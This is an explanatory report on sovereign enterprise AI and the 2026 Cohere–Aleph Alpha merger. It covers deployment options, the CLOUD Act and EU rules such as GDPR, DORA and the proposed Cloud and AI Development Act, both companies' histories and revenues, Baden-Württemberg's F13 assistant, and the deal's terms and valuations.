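# The Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger and competition in sovereign enterprise AI

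## What sovereign enterprise AI means and who buys it

Sovereign AI is AI that a state or an organisation can keep using, inspecting and governing without the consent of a foreign company or government. Suppliers use the word more loosely. Enterprise AI is AI for organisations rather than consumers. It might draft a bank's credit memos, search a ministry's files or summarise a hospital's discharge letters. A small group of companies combines the two by selling large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to governments and regulated industries that do not want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

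Two of those companies, Cohere of Toronto and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, announced on 24 April 2026 that they planned to merge, and they signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. They aim to sell to organisations in finance, defence, energy, telecoms, healthcare and the public sector, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*. Such organisations hold other people's confidential information or run essential services, and many are legally responsible for what their suppliers do.

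### How an organisation runs a large model

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable hardware. Most customers don't have a copy and use the model over the internet instead. An employee types a question, or a program assembles one and attaches the relevant documents, and the model runs on the supplier's servers and returns an answer. The customer buys no hardware and usually pays by the amount of text. The supplier can see that text, decide within the contract how long to keep it, change or retire the model on its own schedule, and close the account.

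The alternatives bring the model closer to the customer. A supplier can install it in an isolated part of a commercial cloud that only the customer's network can reach, or in a sovereign cloud, where data, staff and operations all stay within one jurisdiction. It can also deliver the weights for the customer's engineers to run in their own data centre. The industry uses "private deployment" for both the isolated cloud and the customer's data centre. The most isolated option is an air-gapped system, which has no connection to the internet or the supplier, so someone has to bring in updates on a disk. A customer can also run an open-weight model without a supplier's help. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, but its licence may limit commercial use.

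This kind of control costs money because a company that stays out of the cloud has to buy and maintain its own servers. It also can't rent more when demand rises. The hardware it needs depends on what it does with AI. Tristan Marcelin explains in European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) that training a large model needs high-performance computing, but a powerful server is enough to run one, and an ordinary computer can run a small language model.

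### Five questions of control

An advertisement for "sovereign AI" may refer to almost any of these arrangements. Five questions tell them apart.

1. Where do the data sit? A Munich hospital that sends patient letters to a model in Virginia has moved them out of the EU. The same model on servers in Frankfurt keeps them in.
2. Whose courts can demand them? If an American company runs the Frankfurt servers, a US court can order that company to produce the letters.
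3. Who operates the system and can switch it off? A ministry may keep every file at home and still lose the service overnight, if engineers abroad administer it and their government forbids them to go on.
4. Who holds the model weights? A bank that rents access loses a model when the supplier withdraws it. A bank with a copy on its own machines can go on running it, as far as its licence allows.
5. Who owns the supplier? A domestic company with domestic servers can pass to a foreign buyer, and the courts of the buyer's country may then gain a hold that they did not have when the customer signed.

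An arrangement can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The Munich hospital that uses the American company's Frankfurt servers keeps its data in Germany, but the data is still subject to American jurisdiction. A German agency that uses a German supplier's model over the internet has no foreign owner to worry about, but the supplier can still switch the service off. An agency that ran a Chinese open-weight model in a sealed room would control the data, the operation and the weights, but a foreign company would still have trained the model. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports concern among users outside China that such models favour views the Chinese government approves of. Holding the weights would let the agency test for any such bias, but would not in itself remove it.

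### The CLOUD Act and the European rules

US authorities can demand data stored abroad chiefly because of the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018. The act settled a dispute that had reached the Supreme Court, in which Microsoft had refused to give US investigators emails that it stored in Dublin. Under the act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them. Investigators generally must show a judge probable cause and get a warrant before they can read the content of messages, and a provider can contest an order in some circumstances. Because the act applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, it can also cover a European or Canadian company that does enough business in the United States.

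Encryption protects data less when a language model processes it than when a provider only stores it. A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the keys can prevent a storage provider from reading them. But a language model ordinarily needs readable text, so whoever operates the servers may be able to read it too.

According to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over 70% of the European cloud market, and foreign laws on data access still apply to them when they operate in Europe. EU providers' share of the market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

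European law can conflict with the American statute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets personal data leave the European Economic Area only if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate or the exporter has put safeguards such as standard contract clauses in place, with narrow exceptions. A foreign court order does not by itself meet those conditions, so a US provider served with a warrant for records in Frankfurt may have to break one law to obey the other. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 makes routine transfers to participating US companies lawful, but the Commission holds that it does not resolve the sovereignty concern, because sovereignty also covers the power to keep a service running.

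Banks and insurers have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must vet their cloud providers and plan how to leave those that support important functions. Providers that regulators class as critical must manage their technology risks and test their response to incidents. In Germany, independent auditors examine cloud providers' security controls against the C5 criteria, published by the Federal Office for Information Security, and attest to the result. Since July 2024, German law has required a C5 attestation for cloud services that process patient data in the health system, including those used by hospitals.

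None of these rules excludes American suppliers, and the big US cloud companies hold C5 attestations themselves. But the rules indirectly encourage banks to run models on their own premises, because their compliance officers then have much less to document about foreign access, subcontractors and exit plans.

### Putting sovereignty on a scale

The GDPR, DORA and C5 deal with privacy, resilience and security. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) introduced a scale for sovereignty itself. The Commission wrote it for a tender to supply cloud services to EU institutions. arc42's *EU CSF* lists the framework's eight objectives. Three concern outside power over a service: its strategic position, the laws and courts it answers to, and its supply chain. The other five cover data and AI, daily operation, technology, security and compliance, and environmental impact. Each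 service receives a level from SEAL-0, for no sovereignty, to SEAL-4, for what InfoQ (2025) calls "full" digital sovereignty. SEAL-2 corresponds to data sovereignty, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

The buyer sets the minimum for each objective. In its own €180 million tender, the Commission disqualified any provider that fell short on even one objective, according to Pitkin, who has written on the framework for regulated financial firms. This is stricter than averaging the results, because a provider cannot make up for foreign legal exposure with an excellent data centre.

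The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would extend the use of graded levels from one buyer's tender to public bodies across the EU. Member states would assess the risks and decide which level each service needs. Covington's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes the four levels. The table gives their main requirements and what these would mean for a US-owned provider.

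| Level | Main requirements | Could a US-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign authority | Yes |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU as well; a complete list of software components; source-code audits of foreign ones | Yes, with measures against foreign access to data, interruption and foreign sanctions |
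| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting set conditions |
| 4 | As level 3, with effective control over all software components and a high-grade security certificate | No |

To be recognised at level 3, a country must, among other things, hold a GDPR adequacy decision, have no power to make cloud providers degrade or disrupt their service, and keep its own market open to European providers. These requirements matter for Canada as much as for the United States. Canada's adequacy decision for commercial organisations would meet one condition, but a cloud provider under Canadian control could not reach level 4. The proposal grades cloud services, and no level in Covington's account covers who holds a model's weights. The closest provision is the rule on software components.

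CADA is not yet law. Parliament and the Council of member states decide on it as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), so both must accept the same text. Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and a week later European Parliament Research still listed the act as legislation in progress. Several European interest groups support it, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

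### Why demand grew in 2025 and 2026

Most of the privacy rules predate the current demand for sovereign AI, which grew as trust in Washington declined. Goldman traces the urgency to a growing sense, particularly since Donald Trump's re-election, that American interests no longer align with those of many long-time allies. Trade policy added to the distrust. In February 2025 the White House issued a directive that presented tariffs as a response to foreign digital taxes and rules, and Marcelin counts it as part of US pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rulebook.

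Fear of being cut off lay behind the trade dispute. The European Commission writes that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst makes the same argument for Canada in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026). He says a country that relies on a few outside providers has a single point of failure, which a corporate or political shift elsewhere can trigger. Frosst has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is shared by German chancellor Friedrich Merz, who has no product to sell. *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question". Merz wants Germany to develop and operate its own technology, from hardware to software, and named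 Canada and France as partners.

Defence buyers had begun to act before any new law required it. News broke in April 2026 that the German armed forces would not use Palantir, a US data-analysis company, for a military cloud and AI project and were examining European alternatives, according to Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

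Countries in this position are called "middle powers". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whose argument Goldman summarises, uses the term for most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Leicht sees them as dependent in several ways. They need a niche to share in the growth from AI, foreign defences against AI-powered threats, and computing power, much of which comes through supply chains under American or Chinese control. Few of them could afford to build a rival to the leading American laboratories alone, so they have a reason to pool money and customers across borders.

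Nobody has shown convincingly how much money is at stake. ITPro cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereign AI will make up $600 billion of the $1 trillion spent on AI services by 2030, and a Gartner forecast that spending on sovereign cloud will triple in the next few years. It doesn't define what either figure covers, and the size of the market depends on that definition. The McKinsey estimate is easier to believe if it includes every contract with a clause on data location than if it covers only spending with suppliers free of foreign control.

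### Whether the word is only a label

Sceptics think "sovereign" is often a sales term, and the official texts give them some support. In March 2026 Virkkunen (2026), the Commission vice-president responsible, promised that CADA would bring a harmonised definition of sovereign cloud and AI services. The proposal came out in June, and Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counted the uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in its 129 pages. In a study reported by ITPro, few organisations fully understood the concept, though many were already investing.

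Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, go further and expect the act to preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, without the risk assessment that could move them higher. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with US hyperscalers. The act also leaves hardware out of the assessment, which is the hardest objection to answer. A European model that is hosted in Europe and European-owned will usually run on American-designed processors. Sceptics argue that if the US government can block the supply of these chips, the customer is still dependent even when all five questions have good answers.

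Frosst answers that sovereignty does not mean isolation. Canada's nuclear plants use imported components but remain under Canadian oversight, and he wants AI to work the same way. The comparison is stronger than it may seem, because losing access to imported chips does harm more slowly than losing a supplier's account. Work stops the same afternoon if a supplier closes an account, but if a government blocks chip exports, the machines already in the building keep running with the same weights, and the owner has perhaps years to find replacements. This protection is real but weakens over time, because developers release better models every few months and a copy cut off from updates quickly falls behind.

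Warso and Irion also want Europe to keep pursuing sovereignty. They would extend the assessment to critical hardware and make using several suppliers the default. On the other side, Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that strict rules could push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot support serious AI workloads. A ministry would then have full control of a system that its staff find too weak to use.

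## Cohere and Aleph Alpha before the merger

Cohere and Aleph Alpha were both founded in 2019 to train large language models and sell them to organisations. By the end of 2025, Cohere was valued at about $7 billion and Aleph Alpha at roughly half a billion euros. By then, neither was still trying to match the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (at present mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

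### Toronto and Heidelberg, 2019 to 2022

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere after working at Google. Gomez was the youngest of eight co-authors on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models (Goldman, 2024, *Meet Cohere, Canada's AI 'underdog' that could soon be worth $5 billion*).

The founders decided against a consumer chatbot because free users consume a lot of computing power, and Gomez wanted to avoid that cost. Cohere avoids even more of it in private deployments, where the customer pays for the computing and Cohere charges a fee on top. A supplier that charges by the amount of text processed has to pay for the servers itself.

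Cohere also refused to tie itself to one cloud company. By April 2024 customers could reach its models through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Goldman that the cloud companies would promote their own models first, and that model developers with a close cloud partner might win customers more cheaply.

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, started Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg with Samuel Weinbach and others. They wanted to build a European language model that handled images as well as text, and the state of Baden-Württemberg gave them a prize for the project in 2021, according to Wirtschaft Digital BW's *Entwicklung und Umsetzung eines multimodalen, europäischen KI-Sprachmodells* (2021). In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company released Luminous, which worked in five languages.

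### The half-billion-dollar round

ChatGPT led German politicians and investors to look for a domestic alternative, and Aleph Alpha was the obvious candidate. On 6 November 2023, the company, which had about 60 employees, announced that it had raised more than $500 million (Aleph Alpha, 2023). The leading investors were Bosch's venture arm; IPAI, a publicly supported AI campus in Heilbronn; and Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. The company mentioned research funding and advance licence purchases without giving amounts for either.

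Aleph Alpha broke down its $500 million investment package only in July 2024, after the journalist Thomas Knüwer had questioned the total. The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024) puts the sum at €470 million. Investors paid €110 million for shares, 23% of the total. Another €60 million was in promised orders, which most companies would count as future revenue. The remaining €300 million was research funding.

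Aleph Alpha's research money was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind the retail group, and averaged €30 million a year. All of it went to a separate company, Aleph Alpha Research, which belongs to the non-profit IPAI Foundation, so Aleph Alpha could not spend it on products or sales. Aleph Alpha did have an exclusive licence to sell the research results. The founders gave up no shares for the grant, but it left the company with much less money to compete with than the headline figure. A month later, its French rival Mistral raised €385 million.

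Aleph Alpha's 2023 sales were also far below plan, at just under €1 million against a projected €5.9 million, according to Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement outside Silicon Valley*. The company lost €18.9 million that year, according to Wikipedia's *Aleph Alpha*, which cites the annual accounts. Cohere had a weak year too, with annualised revenue (current income scaled to a year) of just $13 million at the end of 2023, according to a press report relayed by Goldman.

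### Both companies stop chasing size

In August 2024 Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the best models. Its main product became PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public bodies use language models, whether Aleph Alpha trained them or a rival did. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He blamed the cost of computing and industry consolidation.

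People close to the company gave Bergen other reasons, including slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. Aleph Alpha had also turned down a financing offer from the US chipmaker Intel and concentrated on German investors and customers, although some staff wanted to expand abroad. Meanwhile, Luminous received no notable updates. By September 2024 the company had 30 to 40 customers and did 90 to 95% of its business in Germany. Two people familiar with its finances put its annual recurring revenue (ARR, meaning subscription income scaled to a year) at about €20 million.

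Cohere changed course in the same months, turning towards private deployments in the third quarter of 2024. In December it told investors that it would prioritise tailored models over larger ones. Hu reported for Reuters that Cohere would keep training general-purpose models but improve them in ways other than making them bigger. Cohere retreated less than Aleph Alpha did, because its own models remained central to what it sold.

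### F13, an assistant for a state administration

Aleph Alpha's best-known public project shows why selling to governments was hard even for a favoured local company. F13 is an AI assistant for civil servants in Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state. *Integration of artificial intelligence in the administration of Baden-Württemberg* (Nemitz, 2023) reports that the state's Innovation Lab, a unit outside the usual hierarchy, presented the first version with Aleph Alpha in May 2023. The head of the lab says in Schrank's interview *Björn Beck* that public administration will lose about a quarter of its staff within ten years and needs automation to cope. Officials cannot put confidential data into public AI tools, so the state wanted its own.

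An official can use F13 to summarise a long document, help with research or draft an official note with a function nicknamed the "Vermerkomat". The whole system runs in the state's own data centre. The application sends the official's request and documents to whichever language model the state has installed and displays the answer, so the state can replace the model. Bergen reports that when a new version went live in July 2024, an Aleph Alpha model ran one part of the system and a Mistral model ran another.

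Aleph Alpha hoped to sell F13 across Germany. At the launch, it announced that public bodies nationwide would get F13's functions from September, with Schwarz Group's cloud service, STACKIT, as a partner (Aleph Alpha, 2024). But the state's Innovation Lab then turned F13 into an open-source project, and Aleph Alpha built a separate product, the Pharia Government Assistant. In June 2025 the state government told its parliament that Aleph Alpha had no part in the full version of F13, and that the company's share of the prototype's costs had been in the low six figures (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Kontakte der Landesregierung zu Christ & Company*, 2025).

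The state benefited from the split. The government says in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium* (2026) that F13 is now used across the state administration and by teachers and police. Development cost €755,000 in 2024 and €1.212 million in 2025. The government compares this with the most common commercial product, which would cost about €26 a month per workstation, or €1.339 million a month for the administration's 51,500 workstations. The comparison favours F13 because it leaves out the cost of servers and support and assumes that every workstation needs a licence. Even so, total development spending over both years was less than the licences would cost for two months.

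The lab published the code in July 2025, so other authorities can share the work. According to Autarq's *F13*, the contractor is adding software that lets the assistant carry out multi-step tasks, with points where a human must approve. Peter's *F13 in Saarland* reports that Saarland, a smaller state, is running a pilot.

F13 is close to the ideal on the five questions of control. The state keeps the data at home under German law, operates the system and runs open models whose weights it can hold. No foreign buyer can acquire the supplier, because the state and its partners develop the software themselves. But this left little for Aleph Alpha to earn, because Baden-Württemberg wanted to be independent of any supplier, including Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha.

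Not every state can or wants to do this. Hamburg's assistant, LLMoin, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud, and Rhineland-Palatinate chose to pilot it in 2025 on the understanding that staff would keep personal data out of it. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2025) describes both systems. F13's approach is common in the federal administration, however. A study by Öffentliche IT found that federal bodies mostly ran non-European open models on their own hardware and could replace those models with low to moderate effort. Such customers could therefore leave a company that sells only a model without much difficulty.

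Aleph Alpha did better with a buyer that wanted more help. In October 2024 the Federal Employment Agency signed a €19 million framework agreement with the company, according to *The Federal Employment Agency concludes framework agreement with Alep Alpha* (Nemitz, 2024). That was nearly equal to the company's annual recurring revenue at the time, although framework agreements usually set terms and a ceiling without guaranteeing orders.

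### Cohere's figures for 2025

Cohere grew quickly in 2025, but most of the figures come from leaks or outside estimates. Cohere told Wang (2025) on the record that its annualised revenue had doubled since January, that about 85% of its business came from private deployments, and that margins on those deployments reached 80%. The $100 million figure in the article's headline, *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*, came from one unnamed person.

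In August 2025 Cohere announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Two Canadian venture firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led the round, and the US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. A month later Cohere raised another $100 million, which brought its valuation to about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Part of that money came from the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada.

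The most widely quoted figure for Cohere's annual recurring revenue (ARR) in 2025 is about $240 million, against a target of $200 million. It comes from an investor memo that CNBC saw in February 2026. Cohere declined to comment on it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile by a private-company research firm, gives the same figure as its own estimate. The profile also mentions the $200 million target, so the estimate may well be based on the memo. Sacra estimates that ARR was $62 million at the start of 2025, while The Information was told it was $70 million.

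| Date | Annualised or recurring revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $13 million | Press report relayed by Goldman |
| March 2024 | About $35 million | A person briefed on Cohere, in Goldman |
| Start of 2025 | $50 million, $62 million or $70 million | Implied by Wang; Sacra's estimate; The Information |
| May 2025 | $100 million | One unnamed person, in Wang |
| End of 2025 | About $240 million | Company memo seen by CNBC |

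These figures are not quite consistent. According to the memo, growth exceeded 50% in each quarter of 2025. Four such quarters would multiply revenue by more than five (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06), so Cohere would have had to start the year below $48 million. A starting figure of $62 million implies average growth of about 40% a quarter, and $70 million implies about 36%. The published starting figures may be too high, or the memo's growth rate may measure something other than ARR. Cohere's recurring revenue more than tripled from any of these starting figures.

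Cohere's revenue in 2025 must have been far below $240 million if its run rate passed $100 million only in the spring, although Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, calls that figure revenue. The memo's gross margin of about 70% excludes research and most staff costs, so it doesn't mean that Cohere made a profit. The company expected to become profitable before 2029, according to Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*.

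### Schwarz Group's growing hold on Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha's leadership changed the same year. In July 2025 Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business for Schwarz Group, became co-chief executive alongside Andrulis. In October Andrulis gave up his management post. heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* cites a report in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Spörri still drew pay from Schwarz Group on top of his new salary. The other new manager, Ilhan Scheer, came from the consultancy Accenture.

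Andrulis was supposed to chair the advisory board but gave up that role too. In January 2026 Aleph Alpha planned to cut 50 of its 350 jobs, according to Eurofound. Schwarz Group then agreed to buy Bosch's shares. This would raise its stake from just under 14% to about 20%, still less than the 28% that Andrulis kept, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*.

Schwarz Group had more influence over Aleph Alpha than its shareholding suggests. It reportedly had veto rights on some issues, and one of its former managers was running the company. It was also a customer, using Aleph Alpha's technology to draft and compare contracts, and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation funded the research laboratory. So months before Cohere made its offer, anyone who had bought from Aleph Alpha as an independent start-up already had reason to ask again who controlled it.

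### How well the two companies fit

Cohere said it wanted to acquire Aleph Alpha so that it could sell more to governments and companies in Europe's highly regulated markets, according to Mukherjee and Ersen (2026). In Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere*, Gomez says the partnership combines scale, infrastructure and research talent.

Aleph Alpha lacked a competitive general-purpose model, the money to train one and customers outside Germany. Cohere had current models and a fast-growing business, and had raised more than $1.5 billion from investors. Aleph Alpha could offer Cohere public-sector customers in Germany, engineers used to installing AI for them, and research on small specialised models. Its PhariaAI software already ran other developers' models, so adding Cohere's should be fairly easy.

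The case for the merger is weaker where the two companies' products overlap. PhariaAI and North, Cohere's workplace assistant, both apply language models to an organisation's own documents, and one company hardly needs both. Cohere's models also compete with free ones for Aleph Alpha's customers. Aleph Alpha's *Sovereign AI for the Public Sector* advertises an assistant that uses "the latest open-source models", and a ministry satisfied with those has little reason to pay for Cohere's.

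Aleph Alpha also does not bring Cohere a customer base across Europe, since nearly all its business was in Germany, and its home state had shown how easily a public customer could leave. The merger would put a German supplier under Canadian control, which would not help win buyers who insist on European ownership.

In Europe, Cohere most needed money and data centres, and it got these from Schwarz Group rather than Aleph Alpha. On the day the companies announced the merger, Schwarz Group promised $600 million for Cohere's next funding round, about as much as Aleph Alpha's last reported valuation.

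## The merger agreement and its price

When Schwarz Group made its promise on 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha planned to merge but had not signed a contract. They agreed on terms almost five months later. Press reports put the combined company's value at about $20 billion, nearly three times Cohere's valuation of the previous autumn.

### From the first reports to the first money

Reports of merger talks appeared in early April. Some Canadians feared that Cohere would move to Germany, and its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, replied that the company "will always remain headquartered" in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. On 24 April the newspaper *Handelsblatt* broke the news of the deal, and the companies announced it in Berlin with the digital ministers of both countries.

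Mukherjee, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Canadian AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*, reported that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha at an undisclosed price. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the companies' own announcement, published by Schwarz Group's IT arm Schwarz Digits, describes the combination more cautiously, as a plan that shareholders and authorities still had to approve. The companies were still negotiating in late August, when Gomez said they were very close to a deal but declined to give details, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*.

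Gomez announced the definitive agreement on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. On 29 October Cohere announced the first close of its Series E, the funding round that Schwarz Group had promised to lead. A first close means that some investors have committed their money while the round stays open to others.

### Whether the merger is complete

Neither the companies nor any regulator appears to have announced clearance or completion by early December 2026. In September Cohere said the transaction still needed "final regulatory approvals", and *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the closing was due later in the year. On 26 November *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026), based on material from the German news agency dpa, still described the merger only as agreed.

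Aleph Alpha remains a separate company until the merger closes, and the agreement makes the new appointments depend on the closing. Some coverage reads as though the merger had already happened. For example, a report on the Series E in BÖRSE ONLINE, a German investment magazine, called Cohere a Canadian-German company with a second headquarters in Berlin.

According to BetaKit, the deal needed approval from Aleph Alpha's shareholders and from regulators, including the German government and possibly the EU. The German review is probably more important. The German government can examine and block a non-EU buyer's purchase of a German technology company, while EU merger control normally applies only when the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €2.5 billion, far more than these two companies' turnover. A German refusal would be surprising, because the federal government has publicly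 welcomed the merger and approved a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere.

### What the two sides agreed

The combined company will be called Cohere, and Gomez will run it. In April the plan was for a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. By September the plan had changed to dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office kept as a research centre. The change gives the German headquarters equal status with Toronto but does not determine who controls the company.

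Cohere said the merger would raise its staff to more than 1,000. Cohere had just over 500 employees in April, and Aleph Alpha would have had about 300 after the job cuts it planned in January. Together that is about 800, so Cohere must have hired quickly over the summer or be counting future hires.

When the deal closes, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer will become Cohere's chief operating officer, in charge of how the company is organised worldwide. Samuel Weinbach, who co-founded Aleph Alpha, will become chief research officer. Cohere did not announce a post for Aleph Alpha's other co-chief executive, Reto Spörri, who had come from Schwarz Group.

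An anonymous source told BetaKit that Cohere would stay under majority Canadian ownership and control and that its intellectual property would remain in Canada. German ministries that buy from Aleph Alpha will still have a supplier in Heidelberg that is subject to German courts, but its new parent company will be in Toronto.

### Why a 90/10 split makes this an acquisition

*Handelsblatt* reported that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Cohere's existing owners could therefore outvote Aleph Alpha's on any matter that ordinary shareholders decide, unless the contract reserves special rights. Cohere also keeps its name and chief executive. It is in effect buying Aleph Alpha with its own shares rather than merging with it as an equal.

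The companies prefer the word "merger". The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* attributes this to politics, since the word gives the deal the weight that both governments need. Gomez also had a reason to avoid the word "acquisition". While ruling out a sale of Cohere in June 2025, he said, "I think acquisition is failure." Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, described the deal more accurately when he told Mukherjee and Ersen, "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere."

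CNBC reported the exchange differently. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, CNBC reported that Aleph Alpha's shareholders get one Cohere share for every nine shares they hold. How this ratio divides the combined company depends on how many shares each company has. If Cohere has C shares and Aleph Alpha has A, Cohere would issue A/9 new shares. These would make up 10% of the total only if A equals C, which would be a strange coincidence. CNBC's ratio may be the 90/10 split in another form, with one new share for every nine that Cohere's owners already hold.

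### What Cohere is paying for Aleph Alpha

The $20 billion is the reported value of the whole combined company, though a headline such as Deutscher's "$20B deal" can suggest that Cohere is paying that much for Aleph Alpha. If Aleph Alpha's shareholders receive 10%, their stake is worth about $2 billion.

This is more than three times Aleph Alpha's earlier valuation of roughly half a billion euros. The Next Web puts the company's valuation after the November 2023 round much higher, at about €2.7 billion, which would mean that Aleph Alpha is selling at a loss. That figure is hard to reconcile with the round itself, in which investors paid €110 million for shares. At a valuation of €2.7 billion, they would have received only about 4% of the company, yet Schwarz Group alone later held about 20%.

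The price is very high relative to revenue. Aleph Alpha's part of the combined company, $2 billion, is more than 80 times its last reported annual recurring revenue (ARR), which was about €20 million ($24 million) in September 2024. Cohere's part, $18 billion, is 75 times its ARR at the end of 2025. On these figures, Aleph Alpha contributed about 9% of their combined ARR, close to the 10% that its shareholders will get, so the split looks fair if Aleph Alpha's revenue has held up since 2024. Whether either company is worth so many times its revenue depends on the price that outside investors paid in October.

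### The Series E and its valuation

Cohere (2026) announced it was seeking up to C$7 billion in the Series E. According to Dina (2026), the company said the round would value it at C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg gave a valuation of $20.5 billion. The two figures agree after adjusting for currency and the new money.

Bloomberg's figure is a pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the investment. The full round would add up to $5 billion, bringing the post-money valuation to $25.5 billion. C$7 billion corresponds to $5 billion, an exchange rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar, so $25.5 billion is C$35.7 billion.

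The larger figure therefore assumes that Cohere raises the whole C$7 billion. The company would not say how much investors had already committed, though Chadwick told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". If that means at least half, the post-money valuation after the first close was at least C$32.2 billion. Sacra also cautions that a target and a proposed valuation are not a completed round.

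Schwarz Group leads the round. The new investors are Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government, which may invest up to $1.14 billion. Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested in Cohere before. The fundraising target grew quickly from early September, when *The Globe and Mail* reported that Cohere was close to raising between $2 billion and $3 billion.

It is unclear whether the $20.5 billion valuation includes Aleph Alpha. The *Financial Times* and *Handelsblatt* applied the similar April figure of $20 billion to the combined company, and Schwarz Group had promised its money to a funding round in that company. But daily.dev's summary of the April deal applies the $20 billion to Cohere alone. Bloomberg also treats the company as the same business when it compares the new valuation with Cohere's a year earlier, and the merger had not closed when the investors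 signed.

The $20.5 billion pre-money valuation probably includes Aleph Alpha. By October Cohere had signed a contract to issue the new shares, and an investor would normally count them when working out what stake its money would buy. In that case Cohere alone accounts for about 90% of the valuation, or $18.5 billion. If the valuation excludes Aleph Alpha, the combined company was worth about $22.8 billion before the new money, because the $20.5 billion covers only Cohere's 90%.

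### Schwarz Group's structured financing

Schwarz Group promised €500 million (about $600 million) in what it called a "structured financing commitment". An investor in plain equity pays cash for shares at the price of the round and gains or loses with the other shareholders. In structured financing, the investor negotiates further terms. The money might be a loan that later converts into shares, or it might buy shares with a guaranteed minimum return. It might also arrive in stages as the company reaches agreed targets.

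The companies have not published the terms, which greatly affect Schwarz Group's risk. If Schwarz Group bought $600 million of ordinary shares at the full post-money valuation of $25.5 billion, it would own about 2.4% of Cohere, and its shares would be worth $300 million if the company's value fell by half. If it made a convertible loan instead, Cohere would still owe it $600 million after the fall. An investor with such protection can accept a high valuation more easily, so the headline valuation from a deal that includes it is weaker evidence of what ordinary shares are worth.

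The wording matters even more because less than a quarter of the money advertised in Aleph Alpha's 2023 round paid for shares. Some of the new money may also return to Schwarz Group, because Cohere will offer its products on STACKIT, the group's cloud service, and will presumably pay for the servers.

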